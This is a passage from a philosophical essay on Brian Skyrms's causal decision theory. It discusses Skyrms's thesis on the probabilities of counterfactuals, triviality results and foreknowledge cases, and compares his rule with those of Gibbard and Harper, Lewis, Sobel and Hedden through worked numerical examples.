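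The theory uses the chances within each cell, which matters in a case from the philosopher John Hawthorne that Sarah Moss published in 2012. You probably won't make a certain movement tomorrow, but you probably will if you have a rare disease. The disease and the movement together cause death. Schwarz, in *Subjunctive credence and statistical chance*, sets the chance of the disease at 0.1, and the chance of the movement at 0.99 with the disease and 0.01 without it. You are unlikely to have the disease and won't catch it by moving, so you should doubt that you would die if you made the movement. Yet the chance of disease given the movement is 0.099 ÷ 0.108, or about 0.917, and the chance of death given the movement is at least as high.

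Schwarz replies that 0.917 merely reflects the statistic that most people who make the movement have the disease. You either have it already or you don't, so your own chance of having it, given the movement, is 1 or 0, and probably 0. Similarly, most buyers of a certain magazine may be women, but a man would not be a woman if he bought it.

The case is a problem for the common statement of the thesis, which leaves out K and uses only the expected chance of C given A. The formula with K gives about 0.1 even with statistical chances, as long as the cells specify whether you have the disease. Skyrms's conditions on the cells already require this, so the case isn't a problem for the decision rule either.

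Skyrms wanted the thesis to cover the chances of statistical mechanics, the physics of large collections of particles. Schwarz's further worry is that these chances, too, look merely statistical. An ice cube dropped into hot coffee has a very high chance of melting, but a few microscopic arrangements of the ice and the coffee would prevent it. If your ice and coffee happen to be in one of those arrangements, the cube would not melt if you dropped it in. It is then unclear why we should trust the high chance here but not in Hawthorne's case.

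Dropping the ice is no evidence about how its particles are arranged, whereas the movement is strong evidence of the disease. If the agent's credences about the arrangement follow the statistical chances, splitting her cells by arrangement won't change the average, so the rule can use the high chance of melting. It is less clear what makes the conditional about this particular ice cube true or false.

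Santorio (2025), in *Probabilities of Counterfactuals Are Counterfactual Probabilities*, replaces conditional chance with the chance of C under the counterfactual supposition that A, and argues that philosophers were wrong to treat the two as the same. This would help with Hawthorne's case, but it relies on counterfactual supposition, which is close to what Skyrms was trying to explain.

### The triviality results

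Even with the right kind of chance, the thesis conflicts with the usual way of updating credences. Suppose you know that a coin was fair and that you didn't toss it. By the thesis, your credence that it would have landed heads if tossed is 1/2. If you then learn that it would have landed heads, your credence in the conditional rises to 1, so the thesis requires the expected chance of heads to be 1. But you still know that the coin was fair, so the expected chance is still 1/2.

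Schultheis turns this into a general proof that covers any counterfactual in which your credence is strictly between 0 and 1. If you learned that the counterfactual was true, the thesis would require you to be certain that the conditional chance was 1. If you learned that it was false, you would have to be certain that the chance was 0. So your present credence that the chance is 1 must equal your present credence in the counterfactual, which by the thesis is the expected chance. But your credence that the chance is 1 can equal the expected chance only if you give no credence to any chance strictly between 0 and 1, which means you could not believe that a coin is fair.

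The proof does not apply to Skyrms's original view. If the conditional is neither true nor false, you cannot learn that it is true, and its assertability value need not behave like a credence. Leitgeb (2012), in *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals. Part B*, keeps truth values but distinguishes believing that a counterfactual is true from believing its consequent on the supposition of its antecedent. Schwarz finds in both Leitgeb and Skyrms's 1984 book a view on which a counterfactual is true only if the chance of its consequent given its antecedent is 1. On that view, "It would have landed heads" is certainly false of a fair coin, although your credence in heads, supposing a toss, is 1/2.

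Schwarz would rather keep the two kinds of belief together and restrict the use of chances. Leitgeb's triviality proof concerns an agent who knows everything about the world. Schwarz sees no reason for this agent's credences to follow the chances, because the agent has inadmissible evidence. The same seems true of someone who has learned how an untossed coin would have landed.

Schultheis rejects the thesis as it stands and replaces it with one in which the meaning of a counterfactual depends on what the speaker is holding fixed. If you know the chances, your credence in the counterfactual should equal the chance of C given A and the information you hold fixed. Learning something new can change what you hold fixed, so that the same words express a different proposition. In the coin example, you learn the proposition that the words expressed before, but the principle applies to the proposition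 they express afterwards, so no contradiction arises. Schultheis is optimistic that the principle is consistent, but has not proved it in full.

The decision rule does not depend on which reply is best, because it never uses the probability of a conditional. Elstein and Williams (2014), in *Suppositions, Revisions and Decisions*, likewise make counterfactual supposition central to causal decision theory, with conditional chance as its norm, and treat formulations that use conditionals as a separate tradition. But if Skyrms wants to accept Gibbard and Harper's rule as well, he does need credences in conditionals.

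### Evidence about the outcome

Another objection comes from the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. You decline to bet on a fair coin, and it lands heads. It seems plainly true that you would have won if you had bet on heads, because betting would not have affected the toss. But the prior chance of winning, given the bet, was 1/2, and a single head is no evidence that the coin was unfair.

Dorothy Edgington defends the intuition against the objection that it treats the coin as if something had already determined how it would land. She argues that rejecting the intuition would license magical thinking. The winner of a lottery with 10,000 tickets could say, with a very high probability of being right, that she would have lost if she had not rubbed her rabbit's foot. Edgington therefore updates the prior chance on later facts that are causally independent of the antecedent A. The toss is independent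 of your bet, so the chance of winning becomes 1.

Bradley thinks Edgington's restriction to independent facts is too strict. If somebody did toss a coin and it landed heads, then "If somebody had tossed it, it would have landed heads" should get full credence, but how the coin lands is not independent of the toss. He proposes replacing the prior chance with the credence of an ideal expert, who reasons perfectly and knows at each moment everything that anyone could know by then. Your credence in the counterfactual is your expectation of the expert's credence in the consequent C given the antecedent A. For a bet on the coin, this is 1/2 before the toss and 1 after it lands heads.

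None of this affects an agent who chooses before the coin lands and has no special information about the result. But an agent with such information is a problem for the decision rule too. In one of Schwarz's cases, tossing a fair coin yields 1 for heads and −1 for tails, while not tossing yields 0. The agent is confident that she will toss the coin, and has good reason to expect heads. If her credence in heads, given a toss, is 0.8, the rule gives tossing a value of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 when it uses credences and 0 when it uses chances. She should clearly toss, so credences look like the better choice.

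The rule with credences fails in other cases. Schwarz observes that someone who is certain of C will also be certain of C given any act she might do, even an act that would put C at risk. Suppose a reliable oracle tells a woman she will be alive tomorrow, and someone then offers her a dollar to play Russian roulette. Her credence in surviving, given that she plays, is 1, so by the rule with credences she should take the dollar. But the oracle may be right only because she is going to refuse, so here she should go by the chances. Lewis called cases of foreknowledge "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems", and Schwarz finds it hard to see how to restate the rule to handle them.

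### When there is no chance

Suppose you had one more child than you ever actually do. James Joyce thinks the chance that she would grow up to be a dentist is undefined, because nothing in the actual facts makes any particular figure reasonable. If so, Skyrms's formula has no value to average and cannot give the conditional a probability.

Joyce responds by setting limits on the probability of C on the supposition that A. It must be at least the expected chance that C would have, and at most 1 minus the expected chance that not-C would have. Possibilities in which C would have no chance value add nothing to either expectation. For example, if your credence is 0.6 that C would have a chance of 0.01 and 0.4 that it would have no chance value, the lower limit is 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 and the upper limit is 1 − 0.6 × 0.99 = 0.406. If you were certain that C would have a chance of 0.01, both limits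 would be 0.01, as Skyrms's Thesis requires. If you were certain that it would have no chance value, the limits would be 0 and 1, so they would not constrain the probability.

Schwarz doubts that there was ever a definite chance that Christopher Marlowe wrote *Hamlet*, given that Shakespeare did not. He suggests using credences where such chances are missing, since P(C | A and K) can have a value even when K doesn't specify a chance for C. A couple who care whether their next child becomes a dentist can therefore still use Skyrms's rule in its original form, but they lose a safeguard. When a cell and an act determine a chance and the agent's credence matches it, she can be confident that she is not counting the act as evidence about some factor missing from the cell. The couple have no chance value to compare with their credence, so they have to rely on their own judgement that the cell leaves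 out nothing important.

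## Comparison with the counterfactual versions

The oldest version of causal decision theory uses counterfactuals directly. Stalnaker proposed it in a letter to Lewis in 1972, and Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, worked it out and made it public. They take Jeffrey's formula and replace each conditional credence with the credence in a counterfactual, so that an act A is worth

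Σ_C P(if A were done, C would happen) × V(A and C)

In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice has no effect on what is in the opaque box, so her credence that she would get the million if she took only that box equals her credence that the million is there. Taking only the opaque box is worth 1,000,000 × P(million), and taking both boxes is worth 1,000 more, as under Skyrms's rule.

### A determinate outcome for every act

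The counterfactual rule works only if there is always a fact about which outcome each act would have, even for acts the agent never does. Gallow shows what can go wrong, using a bet that costs $100 and returns $1 if a fair coin lands heads. Anyone who takes it loses either $99 or $100. But the coin could land either way, so one might think it false that the agent would lose $99 if she took the bet, and equally false that she would lose $100. Her credence in both counterfactuals is then 0, and the bet is worth

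0 × (−99) + 0 × (−100) = 0

which is also the value of turning it down, so the rule permits her to take it. Skyrms's rule needs only a chance. With a single cell, in which the coin is fair, the K-expectation is

0.5 × (−99) + 0.5 × (−100) = −99.50

The first calculation goes wrong because its weights don't add up to 1. The zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, so an act whose outcomes get no weight can end up anywhere in the ranking. If the agent has $1,000 and measures value by her total wealth, declining is worth 1,000 and the bet is still worth 0, so the rule now forbids the bet. But the rule would also forbid a free bet that paid $1 on heads.

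A defender of the rule can insist that one of the two counterfactuals is true, although nobody can find out which. With a credence of 1/2 in each, the bet is again worth −99.50. As Gallow points out, the rule uses the credence in each counterfactual separately, so it is not enough for "either she would lose $99 or she would lose $100" to be true as a whole while neither half is true.

### Deriving Skyrms's rule

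Skyrms can keep the formula without assuming that one of the counterfactuals is true. By Skyrms's Thesis, the number that goes in for each counterfactual is the expected chance of C given A, and the formula becomes

Σ_C [Σ_K P(K) × Ch(C | A and K)] × V(A and C)

The order of addition makes no difference, so this equals

Σ_K P(K) × Σ_C Ch(C | A and K) × V(A and C)

The chances within each cell add up to 1, so the calculation leaves out no probability, and the coin bet is worth −99.50 whether or not either counterfactual is true.

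This equals the K-expectation if two assumptions hold. First, the agent's credences within each cell match the chances, as they do for someone without inadmissible evidence. Second, V(A and C) equals V(A and C and K), which means K makes no difference to the value of doing A and getting C.

The assumption about value can fail. Suppose a man believes that a gene makes people smoke, and he values having it at −100 because he would hate to pass it on to his children. Smoking is certain to give him pleasure worth 2, and he cares about nothing else. His credence in the gene is 0.3, but it is 0.85 given that he smokes and 0.15 given that he refrains. If he lists only "pleasure" and "no pleasure" as consequences, the value of smoking with pleasure reflects his higher credence in the gene given that he smokes, so it is 2 − 0.85 × 100 = −83, against −0.15 × 100 = −15 for refraining without pleasure.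 He is certain which consequence each act would bring, so the counterfactual rule recommends refraining. The K-expectations are 2 − 0.3 × 100 = −28 for smoking and −0.3 × 100 = −30 for refraining, so Skyrms's rule recommends smoking.

Evidence again affects the counterfactual rule's result, through the values assigned to the consequences. Describing the consequences in full fixes this. The agent's credence that he would get "pleasure, with the gene" if he smoked is 0.3, and with such consequences the counterfactual rule also gives −28 and −30. Gibbard and Harper's theory already avoids the problem because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it starts from the desirability of maximally specific outcomes.

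In *Causal Necessity* (p. 139, quoted by Gallow), Skyrms accepts Gibbard and Harper's theory "given my analysis of the subjunctives involved". Gibbard and Harper assume, at least for purposes of illustration, that the subjunctive conditionals are true or false. Skyrms's qualification lets him accept their formula with his own numbers in it, and those numbers don't have to be credences that anything is true.

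### Lewis's dependency hypotheses

In Lewis's version, from 1981, an act is worth

U(A) = Σ_K P(K) × V(A and K)

Skyrms's inner sum is one way to calculate V(A and K), so his formula is the same as Lewis's, but their cells differ. Skyrms's cells describe the circumstances in which the agent acts. Each of Lewis's is a dependency hypothesis, which describes what each act would lead to by specifying in full which of the things that matter to the agent depend causally on what she does now, and how.

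In the example of the student, where passing is worth 10 and studying lowers her utility by 1, Skyrms's cells were "the exam is easy" and "the exam is hard". The dependency hypothesis for a hard exam is "if she studied, her chance of passing would be 0.8, and if she did not, it would be 0.1". Different circumstances can share a dependency hypothesis. If sitting an easy exam with a fever would give her the same chances of passing, with and without studying, as sitting a hard one in good health, Skyrms puts the two cases in separate cells, while Lewis puts them in the same one.

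Lewis builds his hypotheses from counterfactuals about chances, one for each available act. When the outcomes are determinate, the counterfactuals can be about outcomes instead, and *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* notes that causal decision theory often appears in this form. The student then has four hypotheses: she would pass either way, only if she studied, only if she did not study, or neither way. If her credences in these are 0.3, 0.6, 0 and 0.1,

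U(study) = 0.3 × 9 + 0.6 × 9 + 0 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−1) = 8

U(not study) = 0.3 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 + 0 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 3

Stalnaker's rule groups the same credences differently. The student's credence that she would pass if she studied is 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, so studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−1) = 8. Her credence that she would pass without studying is 0.3, so not studying has an expected utility of 3. Skyrms's rule gave the same values using the easy and hard cells. Gallow's general proof that the two rules agree uses the same regrouping. It assumes that outcomes are determinate and that their descriptions cover everything the agent cares about.

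According to Armendt, Lewis objected that Skyrms's description of the cells is adequate only if it is read broadly, so that the cells are equivalent to dependency hypotheses. On a narrow reading, "factors" are only particular conditions, such as a gene or a hard exam, and a complete list of them may not settle what causes what. A smoker who knows he has the gene may still not know whether smoking is harmful. If he also thinks that his smoking is evidence about whether it is harmful, the conditional credences inside his cells will mislead him, much as Jeffrey's rule would. But Skyrms put rival causal hypotheses into the cells when the agent is unsure about causes, which amounts to the broad reading. Lewis's criticism therefore applies more to the wording of the definition than to the theory as Skyrms used it.

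On the broad reading, the two theories provably agree under fairly mild conditions. Each of Skyrms's cells, together with an act, determines a chance for each outcome. By his analysis of conditionals, the cell therefore settles every counterfactual of the form "if A were done, the chance of C would be x", so it falls inside a single dependency hypothesis. If both partitions meet the conditions of Gallow's theorem about refinement, any extra detail in Skyrms's cells does not change the acts' expected utilities.

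Lewis claimed that his counterfactuals captured all the dependency hypotheses, but he put this claim forward "much more tentatively" than the decision rule. Gallow thinks Lewis worried that there might be no fact about what the chances would be.

### Imaging and foreknowledge

Howard Sobel, in *Notes on decision theory* (1986), and later Joyce used a method called imaging, which doesn't require determinate chances. To evaluate an act A, an imaging function divides each possible world's probability among worlds where the agent does A, according to how things might go if she did. Each world's new probability is the sum of the shares it receives, and the expected utility of A is the average value of the worlds, weighted by these new probabilities. If the shares match the chances that A would produce, and the agent has no inadmissible evidence, the result equals Lewis's and Skyrms's. Sobel thought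 his theory differed little from Lewis's, while Joyce was concerned about cases with no definite chance, like that of the unborn dentist.

The versions differ when a cell excludes an act, because V(A and K) is then undefined. Lewis thought this would never happen to a rational agent, who would keep at least a tiny credence in every combination of act and hypothesis. Listwa (2018), in *The faulty signal problem*, builds on an earlier counterexample by Wlodek Rabinowicz to describe a wider class of decisions in which Lewis's theory gives no recommendation and Sobel's does. Listwa blames conditioning on the act, which Lewis's theory shares with evidential decision theory. Skyrms's inner sum also conditions on the act. This is harmless as long as the act provides no further relevant evidence once the cell is given, but Skyrms's version does no better than Lewis's when the cell excludes the act.

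The versions also differ when the agent has foreknowledge. In *Letters from Long Ago* (2009), Rabinowicz proposes using "centred" chances, which depend on what happens after the choice as well as before it. If the agent tosses a coin and it lands heads, the centred chance of heads, given the toss, was 1. Schwarz's agent has good reason to expect a fair coin to land heads. If she is nearly certain to toss it, centred chances make tossing worth about 0.6, which is the sensible answer, whereas ordinary chances made it worth 0.

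Centred chances also seem to help with the case of the woman with the oracle and the offer of Russian roulette. If she is sure she will refuse, there will be no shot whose result could change her chance of surviving if she played, so the ordinary risk still counts and she should refuse. If she is sure she will play, the oracle's word means that she will survive, and the dollar is worth taking. Rabinowicz admits that centred chances are hard to define precisely.

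The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Adam Bales for a 2016 comparison of the versions in unusual cases. Bales argues that causal decision theory can survive cases of foreknowledge, but that they favour Rabinowicz's version. Gallow argues in *Decision and foreknowledge* that such cases raise no new problem for causal decision theory, and that some of the difficulties are problems for theories of subjunctive supposition. If Gallow is right, these cases count less against Skyrms's version, although Skyrms still has to defend his own theory of subjunctive supposition.

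### Hedden's window

Hedden, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023), rejects the usual view that counterfactual theories are a kind of causal decision theory. His theory evaluates an act by the outcomes that would be likely if the agent did it. He thinks it is different from, and better than, causal decision theory "properly so called", for which his examples are Lewis and Skyrms, because what an act causes can differ from what would happen if the agent did it.

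Suppose you want a window broken and don't care how. A friend has just thrown a rock that will break it if you do nothing. If you throw yours, it will knock your friend's rock aside and break the window. Your throw would cause the window to break, but the window will break whether or not you throw. If a broken window is worth 10 to you and the effort of throwing is worth −1, throwing has a K-expectation of 9 and doing nothing has one of 10.

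Hedden agrees that every existing version of causal decision theory gives this answer, but objects that it conflicts with their guiding idea of judging acts by how likely they are to cause good results. Skyrms did open his 1982 article by writing that practical reason should evaluate actions "in terms of their causal consequences". Gallow regards remarks like this as slips. He distinguishes causing an event from having influence over whether it happens, as Christopher Hitchcock had done in decision theory in 2013. Your throw would cause the window to break, and you would owe the owner a new one. But you have no influence over whether it breaks, and Skyrms defines the cells in terms of influence.

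The formula supports Gallow. It uses the chance of a broken window given each act, which is 1 either way, and the value of the whole outcome, but not which rock breaks the window.

The same goes for Hedden's example of a walk before dinner. You care about having a walk and about getting cake instead of jelly, and the cook has already made one or the other. A walk does not cause itself, so a theory that counted only effects would leave out the value of walking. If the walk and the cake are worth 2 each, jelly is worth 0, and cake and jelly are equally likely, walking has a K-expectation of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 and staying at home has one of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1. The K-expectation of walking includes the value of the walk because V(A and C and K) includes the act.

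A theory that counted only effects would be hard to defend. Sobel often defined expected utility with a special conditional, which is true if the outcome already holds and would still hold given the act, or if the act would cause it. In *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, Schwarz argues that the causal condition is either redundant or takes weight away from worlds that ought to count. In the extreme case, no entire world is a causal consequence of an act, so the only worlds left for each act are those where the agent actually does it. Suppose someone is choosing between 50 cents and a dollar, and her credence that she will take the dollar is 0.1. The expected utility is then 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for the 50 cents and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for the dollar. As in the coin bet, the weights for each act don't add up to 1.

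Hedden disagrees with Skyrms and Lewis on one substantive point. He thinks that if there is no fact about which outcome an act would have, there may be no fact about the chances of its possible outcomes either, and he would then use something like imaging. But he believes outcomes are usually determinate, and when they are, Gallow's results imply that the theories agree.

### What is primitive and what is defined

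Gallow counts Skyrms as a counterfactual theorist because of the statement on page 139. This is fair if one keeps in mind that Skyrms starts with influence and chance and uses them to define the conditional, whereas Lewis starts with the English conditional on its standard reading and uses it to explain causal dependence. Skyrms also thought that causal decision theorists could share the K-partition and "part ways" only in their further analysis of it. Lewis similarly wrote that they "differ mainly on matters of emphasis and formulation".

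So Skyrms and the others differ mainly over what to define in terms of what, and in ordinary decisions this doesn't affect what an agent should do. It can if the English conditional does not hold fixed everything outside the agent's influence. Schwarz discusses an example from Cian Dorr in which a man, Frank, has spent his life defending a deterministic theory of physics, L. Frank would like to give $1,000 to charity but is fairly sure that he won't. On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, it would have taken a small miracle for Frank to give the money, so he should be confident that if he gave it, L would be false and his life's work a mistake. With these counterfactuals, Gibbard and Harper's rule recommends keeping the money.

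For Skyrms, the cells can be "L is true" and "L is false". Suppose that giving is worth 1 to Frank, that having spent his life on a mistake is worth −1,000, and that his credence in L is 0.99. Then

U(give) = 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9

U(keep) = −0.01 × 1,000 = −10

and he should give. Gibbard and Harper's rule gives the same figures if Frank interprets its counterfactuals as Skyrms does, because the expected chance that L is false is 0.01 whichever he does.

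Dorr's solution is that the past would have been slightly different and the laws the same. Schwarz replies that the problem then returns for someone who has devoted his life to a very specific hypothesis about the past. Skyrms's rule can handle this case too, with one cell in which the hypothesis is true and another in which it is false. The rule would have difficulty only with someone who had staked his life's work on both the laws and a complete account of the past, because the cell in which he is right about both would be compatible with only one of his acts.
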